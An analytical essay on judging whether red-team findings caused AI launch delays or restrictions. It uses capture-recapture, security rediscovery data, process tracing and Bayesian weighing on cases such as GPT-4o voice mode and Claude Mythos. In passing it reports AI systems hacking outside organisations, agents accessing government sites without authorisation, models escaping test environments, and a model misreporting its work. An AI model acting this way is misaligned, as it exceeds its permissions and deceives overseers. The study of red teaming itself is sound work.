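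With full lists of both teams' findings, researchers could use capture-recapture, a method biologists developed for counting animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 40% of the next catch have marks, the first catch was probably about 40% of the fish in the lake. In testing, the internal team's findings correspond to the marked fish and the outsiders' findings to the second catch.

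Suppose internal testers find 40 flaws, external testers find 25, and 10 flaws are on both lists. The internal testers had found 10 of the outsiders' 25, or 40%. If they found the same share of all flaws, their 40 flaws are 40% of the total:

Estimated total = (40 × 25) / 10 = 100

Between them the teams found 40 + 25 − 10 = 55 different flaws, which leaves an estimated 45 that neither team found.

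| | Outsiders found it | Outsiders missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal testers found it | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Internal testers missed it | 15 | 45 (estimated) | 60 (estimated) |
| Total | 25 | 75 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The estimate is rough because it depends heavily on a small number of shared flaws. With 8 shared flaws instead of 10, it would be 125, and with 12 it would be about 83.

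The most useful number for the causal question is 15, the count of flaws that only the outsiders found. If staff would have fixed everything on their own list before launch, at most 15 of the outsiders' 25 findings can be but-for causes of a repair. Comparing the two lists gives this number directly, without any estimation. The 45 is useful for deciding whether to pay for more testing.

The estimate of 45 assumes that the teams' findings are independent, so that a flaw on one team's list is no more likely than any other flaw to be on the other's. This assumption is usually wrong because some flaws are easier to find, and both teams find those. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, so the formula underestimates the number of flaws.

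The error can be large. Suppose the model has 200 flaws, 40 of them easy to find and 160 hard. Internal testers find 24 easy flaws and 16 hard ones, while outsiders find 15 easy and 10 hard. If the teams are independent within each group, they should share about 9 easy flaws and 1 hard one. The lists again contain 40 and 25 flaws with 10 in common, so the formula gives a total of 100, which implies that neither team has found 45 of them. The true number of unfound flaws is 145, over three times as many. Similar training, the same published attacks or a hint from the developer would also make the estimate too low.

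Dividing up the work has the opposite effect, making the formula's total too high. If a developer sends outsiders to test biological risk while its own staff concentrate on privacy, their findings will overlap little even if each team finds nearly everything in its own area. The total can also be too high when the teams test different snapshots, because engineers may have fixed a flaw the first team found before the second team started. Apollo had an early snapshot of Opus 4, whereas Anthropic tested many, so even complete lists from both would need careful sorting before anyone applied the formula.

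Whether two teams found the same flaw also depends on how the developer groups their findings. Apollo reported worms and forged documents, while Anthropic's staff reported attempts to buy nuclear material and stolen identities. These are different behaviours, but if over-compliance explains them all, both teams found the same flaw. A developer that groups findings by cause rather than behaviour will report more overlap, which will make its outside testers look more redundant.

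### Flaws the developer might have found later

The 15 flaws that only the outsiders found are missing from the internal list on the day someone compares the two. Staff usually go on testing until launch, and they might have found some of these flaws in the remaining time. To estimate how many, suppose that staff have a discovery rate of 0.1 a week for each flaw, and that this rate stays constant. The chance that a flaw stays hidden for one week is exp(−0.1), or about 90%. Over four weeks it is exp(−0.4), or about 67%. The chance that staff find the flaw before launch is therefore:

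1 − exp(−0.1 × 4) ≈ 0.33

On these figures, staff would have found about 5 of the 15 flaws before launch. The launch therefore needed about 10 of the outsiders' 25 findings, rather than the 15 counted from the lists alone.

The developer also has to find the flaw early enough to repair it. If a repair takes two weeks, only discoveries in the first two of the four weeks leave enough time, and the chance falls to 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. So when a flaw takes a long time to fix, an outside report can matter a great deal even if staff would have found it shortly afterwards.

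Assuming the same constant rate for every flaw probably overstates what staff would find. Eric Rescorla's *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005) cites an argument that the returns from testing a large system diminish quickly once the most obvious bugs are gone. A flaw that staff have missed for months is likely to be harder than average for them to find. If half of the 15 flaws have a rate of 0.2 a week and internal methods cannot find the other half, the average rate is still 0.1, but the average chance of discovery in four weeks drops from 33% to about 28%. A push before launch could raise the rate, as would a new internal test aimed at the right kind of flaw.

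### How often security researchers find the same vulnerability

Software security researchers have tried to measure such rates because governments that keep vulnerabilities secret want to know how soon someone else will find them. In the RAND Corporation study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used data from a private group they call BUSBY on more than 200 exploits for zero-day vulnerabilities, which have no public fix. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the vulnerabilities in the group's stockpile. The figure was 0.87% for a typical 90-day period and about 40% for the whole 14 years.

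Ablon and Bogart also fitted a survival model to the same data. Like the calculation above, it assumes a constant rate of discovery, but it gave exploits an average life of 6.9 years. That implies about a 13% chance of discovery in the first year, more than twice the 5.76% yearly figure. The choice of cases probably explains much of the gap. The model used only 127 exploits that were clearly either still secret or publicly known, while the yearly figure also included exploits of uncertain status and some whose vulnerabilities had disappeared when programmers revised the code.

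In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports instead. They examined 2,679 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that 12.7% had been reported by more than one party. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for the Android operating system. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, it was 3.5%, but that was only 2 of 57 vulnerabilities, and the records were incomplete. For instance, the Heartbleed bug wasn't recorded as a duplicate, although two groups had found it within days of each other.

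These figures are revised. In the paper's first version, other researchers rediscovered 15% to 20% of vulnerabilities within a year, according to Naked Security, the security company Sophos's news site. Herr and his co-authors then realised that many of Chrome's "duplicates" were bugs that Google's automatic testing system had found repeatedly or that one person had reported twice. They checked the records by hand and kept only duplicates from different parties. An earlier team had put Chrome's rate at 4.6%, less than half the revised figure for the same product.

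The two 2017 studies also measured different events. Ablon and Bogart counted a rediscovery only if someone made the vulnerability public, whereas Herr and colleagues needed only a second report to the vendor. BUSBY's researchers may also have used different methods and looked for different bugs than people who report bugs to vendors. Ablon and Bogart note that fuzzing, which runs a program on automatically generated inputs, often finds different vulnerabilities than reading the code does. *Taking Stock* could observe duplicates only until the vendor issued a patch, after which people have little reason to report the bug. A vendor that patches slowly will therefore seem to have more rediscovery.

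The estimates differ widely over about a month, which is closer to the time left before a launch. The average life of 6.9 years that Ablon and Bogart found implies about a 1% chance of rediscovery in four weeks. *Taking Stock* found rediscovery rates of 6.9% for Chrome and 13.9% for Android in the first month after the original report. All three are well below the 33% in the invented example.

That doesn't make 33% too high for an AI developer. The security studies mostly estimate whether anyone else will find a flaw, but what matters before a launch is whether the developer's own staff will find it while they are testing intensively. Staff can also inspect training data and compare snapshots, which is how Anthropic noticed its missing dataset. Security records are especially likely to omit internal discoveries. People connected with Cisco, Apple and OpenSSL told Herr and colleagues that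 internal fixes might go unrecorded. In one Chrome case from 2012, two outsiders reported the same bug a week apart, and a Google employee then commented that Google had found it too. If only one outsider had reported it, the study would have missed the overlap.

Internal and outside testers can find the same flaw within weeks of each other. Google discovered a flaw in Chrome's speech recognition on 17 January 2015, and the Zero Day Initiative, an outside programme, reported it on 5 February. If Google had found the flaw 20 days later, the outside report would have come first and might have seemed essential to the repair, even though Google's own testing was about to prompt it.

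The finding most likely to apply to AI models is that flaws that are easier to find are more often reported more than once. Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounty programmes, told Herr and colleagues that 16.9% of its most severe vulnerabilities had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down and 25.8% in the third. Severity is only a rough guide to difficulty, but the pattern fits the Opus 4 case, in which both teams noticed the blatant over-compliance. The percentages are much less likely to apply, because duplicate bug reports can usually be traced to the same lines of code, whereas an AI flaw may show up under many different prompts. Duplicate rates from an AI bug bounty or red-teaming contest would be a better guide if the organisers decided in advance what counts as the same flaw and recorded what the developer's staff had already found.

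## When a delay or restriction had other possible reasons

Even if only the red team found a flaw, the developer might have made the same launch change without that finding, because companies also hold models back for technical, commercial and legal reasons. These causes tend to leave different evidence, so an outsider can sometimes tell them apart.

### Six rival causes

| Possible cause | Trace it would probably leave |
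|---|---|
| Unfinished product | The late release arrives with better speed, reliability or features, and harmless features are late too |
| Shortage of computing capacity | The developer's other models suffer outages or usage caps, and access widens when new hardware arrives or the model becomes cheaper to run |
| Legal exposure | A lawyer's letter, a lawsuit or a new law comes before the change, which covers only the disputed feature or the countries where the law applies |
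| Public or political pressure | Critics or officials demand something shortly beforehand, the change answers their complaint, and rival companies make similar announcements |
| Recent incident | The developer has a dated incident report and halts several activities at once, including some in which nobody had found a flaw |
| Precaution already planned | A policy, schedule or draft from before the finding already contains the restriction |

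If a red-team finding led to a delay or restriction, there should be a report of the finding dated before the decision, and the change should fit the flaw. In the case of a delay, the release should also follow fairly soon after testers confirm the repair.

Customers notice outages, but legal advice usually stays confidential, so the lack of a published lawyer's letter is weak evidence that lawyers played no part. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm from its models. Every launch carries that risk, so lawyers can advise caution even when no particular dispute prompts them.

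KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists five cases, which came to light between 21 July and 28 September 2026, of AI systems hacking or trying to hack outside organisations. Any delay that autumn, whatever its cause, came soon after an incident, so the timing is very little evidence that an incident caused the delay.

### GPT-4o's voice mode

In May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a new voice mode for GPT-4o and promised to start releasing it to paying subscribers within weeks. On 25 June it announced that it needed another month. OpenAI said it was improving the model's ability to detect and refuse certain content, improving the user experience, and preparing its infrastructure to serve millions of people in real time. Only the work on refusals is clearly about safety, while the other reasons amount to an unfinished product and a shortage of capacity.

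OpenAI also faced a legal dispute over Sky, one of the voices in the demonstration. Sky reminded many listeners of Scarlett Johansson, who had played an AI assistant in the film *Her*. Johansson said she had turned down a request from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to voice the product, and that her lawyers had written to ask how the company made Sky. OpenAI withdrew the voice about a week after the demonstration but maintained that it belonged to a different actress and was not an imitation. The lawyers' letters and the removal of only the disputed voice fit a response to legal risk. But OpenAI had other voices, and it announced the delay about five weeks later, so the dispute explains the removal of Sky much better than it explains the delay.

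Meanwhile, more than 100 outside red teamers were testing successive versions of the model from early March to late June. OpenAI's system card includes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice like the red teamer's. OpenAI described such cases as rare. It added a classifier that checks whether the model is still using the preset voice and blocks the output if it isn't.

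The red-team data clearly contributed to that safeguard, but it is much less clear that red teaming led to the broader rule that the model may speak only in preset voices. OpenAI announced the rule with the demonstration on 13 May, before Johansson's complaint, so the dispute can't have caused it. Early red teaming could have, but OpenAI already knew about the risk of voice cloning. In March 2024 it had held back Voice Engine, a tool that copies a voice from a 15-second sample, because people might misuse it.

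OpenAI published nothing that ties the imitation finding to the delay. Its June announcement mentioned refusing content, which seems to mean declining bad requests, whereas the model had imitated red teamers without being asked. OpenAI may have had both problems in mind. When the first subscribers received voice mode on 30 July, it still lacked the video and screen-sharing features from the demonstration, which is consistent with the product being unfinished. At most, the evidence shows that red teaming shaped one safeguard and that the delay had several causes, which may have included the imitation finding.

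### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of the model's skill at hacking. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that the model's "large increase in capabilities" had led it to decide against making the model generally available. Instead, it gave a limited set of partners access through Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme.

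The evidence for that skill came mostly from capability tests. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the system card, reports that the model succeeded in 84% of attempts on a test of exploiting Firefox flaws, compared with 15.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Outside testers confirmed that it was the first model to complete a private simulated network attack from start to finish. These results measure the model's capabilities rather than flaws a red team found in its safeguards, and a developer could have obtained them without any red teaming.

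According to the same summary, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards a model needs, did not require the restriction. Anthropic chose to impose it, so other motives could more easily have played a part than if the policy had required it.

Sceptics suspected that Anthropic limited access to the model because it couldn't serve everyone. Lee (2026) reported in a Bloomberg opinion column, *Anthropic’s Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI*, that this accusation grew louder as outside analysts questioned how much more capable the model was and as Anthropic's services became less reliable. Anthropic replied that its only motive was safety.

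A leak from before the announcement makes "purely" hard to accept. On 26 March, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on a draft blog post that Anthropic had accidentally left in a public data store. In the draft, Anthropic called the model expensive to run and not yet ready for general release. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* quotes a plan to make it "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic was also short of capacity at the time. The Information reported that Anthropic's annualised sales had more than doubled to $19 billion in two months and that its products had become less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up. A model this expensive would probably have reached few customers in April even if it had been harmless.

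But the draft also supports the safety reason. In it, Anthropic wrote that the model was far ahead of any other at cyber tasks, and that the company would give organisations early access so they could strengthen their software before attackers had similar tools. Cost can explain why only a few organisations got access, but not why Anthropic chose cyber defenders over its biggest spenders.

The June release is even better evidence that the worry about hacking was real and affected who received which model. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biological requests, while Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, went only to a small group that included cyber defenders. If capacity had been Anthropic's only problem, it would have had little reason to keep Mythos 5 restricted once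 it could offer a model of the same class to everyone.

This doesn't settle how long Anthropic would have waited with plenty of chips. In October, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February and made them generally available in June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place (Constantin, *I take responsibility*, 2026). Anthropic may also have made the models cheaper to run during those four months. *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the public release came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed for a stock market listing. The listing gave Anthropic a commercial reason to end the restriction, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic imposed the restriction.

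Either the hacking risk or the cost alone would therefore probably have been enough to rule out an unrestricted general release in April. The restriction may also have changed the launch plan very little, because the March draft, the earliest plan the public has seen, already began with a small group of cyber defenders and widened access gradually. That plan drew on what Anthropic called "our own testing", which could include internal red teaming, but no public evidence shows that a red-team finding was needed.

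### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI said that it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because the model behaved worse than its predecessor, whereas Anthropic had said that its own model was too capable. Boston 25 News (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Astra was less honest about its work than its predecessor and worse at keeping to its assigned task.

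The internal tests behind this finding were probably evaluations rather than open-ended attacks, because the easiest way to show that a model has regressed is to run the same tests on it and its predecessor. Earlier red-team findings may have shaped those tests, but no report of the decision credits a red team.

OpenAI's delay had several other possible causes. The company had paused training only the week before, and Beaumont notes in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the pause followed its disclosure that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington the next day. Altman had just admitted that the company had disclosed incidents more slowly than it wanted to.

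The White House meeting explains the timing of the announcement better than the decision. OpenAI made the announcement on the day the *Wall Street Journal* broke the story, so the story may have determined the date. If OpenAI wanted to look responsible in front of the president, it could also have found a less embarrassing way than saying that its newest model deceived people more.

The training pause is a more serious alternative explanation. OpenAI would normally fix this kind of behaviour with further training, but if the pause covered GPT-6.1 Astra, it couldn't have done so in time for the October launch. In that case, the tests would have revealed a fixable problem, and the earlier incidents would have prevented a timely fix.

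Ordinary product quality may have mattered too. An assistant that claims to have finished work it hasn't done is a bad product as well as an untrustworthy one. Jain described a trade-off between keeping the model within its assigned scope and stopping it from giving up as soon as a task became difficult. A product manager would face this trade-off even if nobody had raised a safety concern. TechRadar's *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* predicted that a modified version would appear fairly soon, in which case the cancellation would amount to a delay for repairs.

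At most, the evidence shows that internal tests gave OpenAI enough reason to withhold this version under the standard it was applying in September. Jain said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", but outsiders can't tell whether the bar had been as high in June, before the incidents. If OpenAI raised the bar because of the incidents, and the model would have passed the old one, then both the incidents and the test results were but-for causes. Even with clean results, OpenAI might not have launched the model in October, given the training pause and the political pressure.

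### Anthropic's delays of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced several delays in one essay, and some reports confused them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, wrote that Anthropic was pausing the release of its latest model for six weeks. The six-week delay was to pretraining, the first stage of training, for a model Anthropic had not yet built. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January, according to an Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

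Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* shows that the release pause was a separate decision. Anthropic had stopped the general release of some new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect forbidden uses. It had also limited its staff's use of another model while it strengthened monitoring. Only the release pause clearly changed a launch. The pretraining delay may postpone a future launch, but Anthropic could make up the time later.

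Amodei said that no incident prompted the pretraining delay. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, by Amodei's account, Anthropic acted proactively, mainly to gain time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve alignment. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports how Anthropic was using the time: it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved.

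NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic disclosed in its stock market filing that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month, to protect its weights and intellectual property from theft. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, dates the filing to 26 October and treats this as the delay that Amodei announced in November, which is very likely right. Anthropic had therefore decided on the delay at least five weeks before the essay, so Amodei didn't invent it to accompany the essay.

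The filing date also makes it less likely that a METR report alarmed Anthropic into slowing down. METR reported on 5 November, after the filing, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR had been working inside Anthropic since August, so it could have shared early results, though Amodei didn't cite them as a reason.

Other causes are harder to rule out. Anthropic had a safety reason to protect its model weights, because a thief could run the model without its safeguards, but it also had a commercial reason, because the weights are among its most valuable property. The delay may also have been partly due to the restricted clusters taking longer to build than expected. In the same filing, Anthropic also disclosed that four models had got out of their test environments and into live computer systems. Amodei denied that any incident triggered the delay,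 but months of incidents may still have raised the standard he wanted the company to meet.

Mathur reports that Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These issues were not in a model or its safeguards, and Amodei did not say that they prompted the delay.

Anthropic most likely delayed pretraining as a precaution, no later than the end of October, and mainly to protect its weights. Nothing public links that decision to a red-team finding. The release pause is more likely to have resulted from one, because Amodei wrote of the classifiers that "we found they were not yet at the standard" more capable models require. Either red teaming or an internal evaluation could have exposed that weakness, and Amodei didn't say which did. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so the pause either began after that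 or applied to other models.

Later commentary has not added an explanation for the delay. Two days after the announcement, thezvi argued in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a real sacrifice and is sometimes forced to act by pressures that aren't obvious, but did not claim to know which happened here. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with safety progress by January.

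### "Safety reasons" and "red teaming" are different claims

OpenAI and Anthropic cited safety in all four cases but never credited a red team with the delay or restriction. A company that cites safety is describing what it wanted to avoid. Showing that it learned about the danger from red teaming takes further evidence.

A company can have a safety reason for a delay or restriction without any finding. Anthropic had reason to protect its model weights as long as it believed someone might try to steal them. OpenAI applied its strictest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution. It also delayed gpt-oss to run more safety tests, and outside reviewers later checked the model's risk experiments. In other cases, a finding exists but came from a source other than red teaming, such as the internal tests of GPT-6.1 Astra.

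Showing that red teaming caused a delay attributed to "safety reasons" requires evidence that a specific finding prompted the decision and that red teamers made that finding. Test findings very probably prompted the decision about GPT-6.1 Astra, but red teamers probably didn't make them. Red teamers observed the voice imitation in GPT-4o's voice mode, but there is no evidence that it prompted the delay.

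A red-team finding can also lead to a change through one of the six rival causes. Suppose a red team discovers that a voice assistant copies its users' voices, and the developer fixes the problem mainly because its lawyers fear a lawsuit. The fear of a lawsuit is a rival explanation only if the lawyers would have demanded the same fix without the red team's report. Otherwise, it links the finding to the fix. So a document showing that a company acted for legal or commercial reasons does not by itself rule out red teaming as a cause.

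### What a company gains and loses by citing safety

A safety reason often sounds better than the alternatives. A business choosing an AI supplier will worry if the supplier says it can't keep its servers running, but may be impressed to hear that a model is too powerful to release.

A reputation for caution also helps with hiring. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which announced the November delays, says that many recruits joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will copy the practices, and he sees a similar effect among customers and in the media. He presents this as a way to make the industry safer.

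Tech Trenches also suspects a political motive. It argues that Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion, could afford the kind of testing and waiting periods Amodei wants Congress to require, but that they would be a heavy burden for a smaller company trying to catch up. The post points out that Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay to investors as a business risk and then, after the listing, presented it as safety leadership.

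Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the essay, but this is poor evidence that investors rewarded the delay. The index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes at the close of trading, which forced index funds to buy the stock. Tech Trenches, despite its hostility, says it can't tell how much of the rise came from the essay.

The usual reply is that caution hurts a company's business. Amodei said that holding back the Mythos-class models had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", and that competitors sometimes use its strict biological safeguards as a selling point against it. In the filing, Anthropic warned investors that training pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind competitors. These are real disadvantages, and a company that cared only about its image could find less damaging ways to look responsible. But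 Amodei has a reason to stress them, since he gave the Mythos example while defending Anthropic against a critic.

But if Anthropic had too few chips to offer Mythos to everyone, it would have lost sales whatever reason it gave, and citing safety would not have added to the loss. The lost lead is good evidence of a safety motive only if Anthropic could have released the model earlier, which the sceptics doubted.

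A company's explanation is more believable when it admits a flaw, because the company could have avoided the damage to its reputation by giving another reason. OpenAI could have blamed GPT-6.1 Astra's absence on a chip shortage or said that it wanted to polish the product. Instead, it told customers that its newest model was more likely to mislead them than the previous one. That makes OpenAI's explanation more believable than Anthropic's claim that Mythos was too capable, which also advertised the model. Anthropic's admission that its misuse classifiers were not good enough is believable for the same reason as OpenAI's.

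A false statement in a stock market filing can lead to legal penalties, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing is therefore stronger evidence than the essay that the delay was real and that protecting the weights was one of its purposes. But the filing may still be incomplete, since Anthropic could truthfully tell investors about weight security without listing every reason for the delay.

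## How to weigh the evidence in a single case

A company's explanation is only one piece of evidence about why a launch changed. Outsiders may also have dates, version histories and details of the change, and they need a way to combine them. Political scientists face a similar problem when they try to explain a single event, such as a revolution, because they can't rerun history without the suspected cause. They use process tracing, which tests explanations of one case by looking for the evidence we should expect if each were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much passing strengthens an explanation and how much failing weakens it.

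### The four tests

The weakest kind of evidence about whether a red team's report prompted a fix is a "straw in the wind," which favors one answer without settling the question. For example, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT agent's protections against prompt injection "were informed by" human red teaming. OpenAI is a little more likely to write this if red-team reports prompted the protections, but it could truthfully write it even if they didn't, because engineers who talk to testers nearly always learn something from them.

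A hoop test is one that a true explanation has to pass. If the code history shows that engineers finished a fix before the red team's report, the report can't have prompted it. Passing this test proves much less, because every later fix passes, including any that engineers had scheduled months before the report.

A smoking gun is evidence that would be very hard to explain if the claim were false. A change log in which the engineer cites the red team's report as the reason for the fix comes close, but the engineer might have attached the report to a fix that was already under way, or filled in the log from memory weeks later. If the log doesn't cite the report, the claim may still be true, since engineers don't always write down why they changed something.

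A doubly decisive test either confirms or refutes a claim, depending on the result. For example, a developer might require its engineers to record what prompted each fix before they start work, in a log that nobody can edit afterwards. The entry would confirm that the red-team report prompted the fix if it lists the report as the source, and refute that claim if it lists an internal test instead.

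Tests with the same label can differ in strength. Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, argues that passing a hoop test supports an explanation more when few other things would pass. Engineers may make hundreds of fixes in the month before a launch, all of them after a red-team report that arrived the previous month, so timing alone is weak evidence that the report caused any one fix. A fix made within a day of the report's arrival, in the exact component it named, is stronger evidence because far fewer fixes meet that description. Failing to find a smoking gun can also count against the explanation. If a developer's engineers nearly always cite the red-team report behind a fix, a fix with no citation probably had another origin.

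Even a perfect change log shows only that the report prompted the fix, not that the report was necessary, because an internal test that was already planned might have prompted the same fix. Mahoney suggests testing for necessity through an intermediate step. If the fix could not have happened without the step, and the step could not have happened without the report, then the report was necessary. Suppose a developer freezes its code a week before launch and then accepts only fixes with an emergency ticket. If only the red team can open such a ticket, and only by filing a report, then any fix made during the freeze required a red-team report. If internal testers can open one too, the argument fails, because the ticket could have come from them.

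### Explanations that can both be true

Collier's four tests work best when explanations compete, so that strong evidence for one counts against the others. But mutually exclusive explanations are very rare, as Zaks (2017) points out in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*. Some causes work independently. A red-team report and a lawyer's letter might each lead a company to add the same filter, and proof that managers acted on the letter would not show that they ignored the report. Other causes work together, like the red-team finding and the fear of a lawsuit in the voice assistant example. In that case, evidence of the legal motive can make the red team's role more likely.

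We can ask whether the change would have happened without a particular finding, instead of asking which cause was the real one. The two possible answers exclude each other, and if the finding was necessary, other causes may have been necessary too.

### Weighing evidence with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine several pieces of evidence. Its most convenient form for comparing two explanations is:

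posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that an explanation is true before we look at the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the explanation is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the explanation is false.

The figures in this example are invented. A red team reported a flaw, and the developer launched the model with a fix. We want to know whether the finding was necessary, meaning that the developer would have launched without the fix if nobody had made the finding. Suppose the prior probability that it was necessary is 0.30, perhaps because that was the probability in similar launches. The prior odds are then 0.30 / 0.70, or about 0.43.

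We then learn that the fix closely matches the reported flaw. Suppose a close match has a 90% chance if the finding was necessary and a 30% chance if it wasn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.30 = 3.

We also learn that the fix was absent from the developer's newest build on the day before the report. We check the newest build because testers often have an older checkpoint, and engineers may have made the fix since then. If the finding was necessary for the fix, the fix must be absent from the newest build. If it wasn't necessary, suppose engineers were equally likely to have made the fix already or to make it later for another reason. The fix would then be absent half the time, so the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.5 = 2.

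Posterior odds = 0.43 × 3 × 2 ≈ 2.57

Posterior probability = 2.57 / (1 + 2.57) ≈ 0.72

The remaining 0.28 is the probability that something else, such as Friday's internal test, would have prompted the fix later. The old build provides no evidence about this, because it would lack the fix whether or not Friday's test was going to find the flaw.

Bayes' rule also shows how the four tests differ. The figures below, also invented, are for the easier claim that the report prompted the fix.

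| Test and evidence | Chance of the evidence if the report prompted the fix | Chance if it did not | Ratio if we find the evidence | Ratio if we look and it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind: the developer says red teaming "informed" its safeguards | 0.60 | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Hoop: the fix is later than the report | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 0 |
| Smoking gun: the change log cites the report | 0.40 | 0.02 | 20 | 0.6 |
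| Doubly decisive: a locked entry, made before work began, names the report | 0.95 | 0.01 | 95 | 0.05 |

Fairfield and Charman (2015), in *Formal Bayesian Process Tracing*, consider the labels unnecessary because the strength of evidence is a matter of degree, which the ratio already measures. In one published example they cite, a "smoking gun" had a 20% chance of appearing under one hypothesis and a 5% chance under the other. The ratio is only 4, so the evidence is useful but far from conclusive.

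They prefer to measure evidence in decibels (10 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio) and suggest that about 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, should count as decisive. The two pieces of evidence in the worked example have a combined ratio of 6, or about 8 decibels, and even the locked log entry comes to only about 20. By this standard, public evidence about a launch will seldom be decisive.

### Invented numbers and overlapping evidence

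Fairfield and Charman are also wary of their own method. They used it to explain why Chile abolished a regressive tax benefit in 2005, comparing four explanations against six pieces of evidence. They had to revise their probabilities several times before the figures were reasonably consistent, and they couldn't promise that they would reach the same figures if they started again. The analysis was also longer than the original article, which had covered three other cases too. They warn that putting numbers on this sort of evidence can make it look more precise than it is, and that giving a range doesn't solve the problem because the ends of the range are also guesses.

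The worked example has the same weakness. With a prior of 0.10 instead of 0.30, the answer falls from 0.72 to 0.40, and with a prior of 0.50 it rises to 0.86. If we keep the prior at 0.30 but use ratios of 2 and 1.5, the answer is 0.56. Nobody outside the company could say with confidence which of these figures is right. Fairfield and Charman think numbers are more useful for finding out where people disagree. For instance, a developer and a critic might agree that a fix matches the report and discover that they disagree only about whether internal testers would have found the flaw.

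Evidence can also overlap. When we multiplied the ratios of 3 and 2, we assumed that the match did not change how much we learn from the old build. Suppose instead that a fix engineers had already finished would match the report only 10% of the time, because they would have designed it without seeing the report. A fix prompted later by another test would match 50% of the time. The average is still 30%, so the match still has a ratio of 3. But the match makes an already finished fix unlikely, and that is the only possibility we could rule out using the old build. The ratio for the old build therefore falls from 2 to 1.2, and the final probability falls from 0.72 to 0.61.

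Fairfield and Charman's general rule is to judge each piece of evidence in light of what we have already counted. We can consider the evidence in any order, as long as we follow the rule throughout. In their example, someone tells an interviewer a story that appeared in a newspaper months before. If the person read the article, the interview may only repeat it.

Statements about red teaming overlap when government testers refer readers to the companies' own posts for details. Fairfield and Charman advise treating the evidence as "this source says X" rather than as X. Here, the evidence is OpenAI's statement that a report led to a patch, and the likelihood ratio depends on how likely OpenAI would be to say so if the patch had been coming anyway.

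### ChatGPT agent's biological safeguards

OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 with many biological safeguards and several recent patches to them. The safeguards and the patches had different causes, although it would be easy to credit red teaming with both.

OpenAI trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up two layers of automatic monitoring that cover all of the agent's traffic, and prepared to ban users who seek help with biological weapons. It did this because its own rules require such safeguards for launches it classes as "High" in biological and chemical risk, as it had classed this one. OpenAI defines High as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but chose the classification as a precaution because the agent was slightly more capable than earlier models that were already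 "on the cusp" of High.

Some of the capability evidence came from experts testing the model by hand. Two virologists from SecureBio spent about 10 hours red teaming it, and seven other experts spent three to five hours each on a version that refuses nothing. Their reports may have influenced the classification, but OpenAI attributed its decision to small improvements accumulated across several models and did not name any red-team finding as the reason.

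The claim that red-team findings about ChatGPT agent caused all of its safeguards fails a hoop test, because the safeguards existed in some form before anyone attacked the agent. OpenAI described them as building on more than a year of work, and AISI first tested an earlier version of them on the o3 model. Red teaming may still have influenced that earlier work. All sixteen of the biosafety experts who later attacked the agent had previously helped red-team OpenAI's reasoning models and safeguards.

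### The patches to ChatGPT agent

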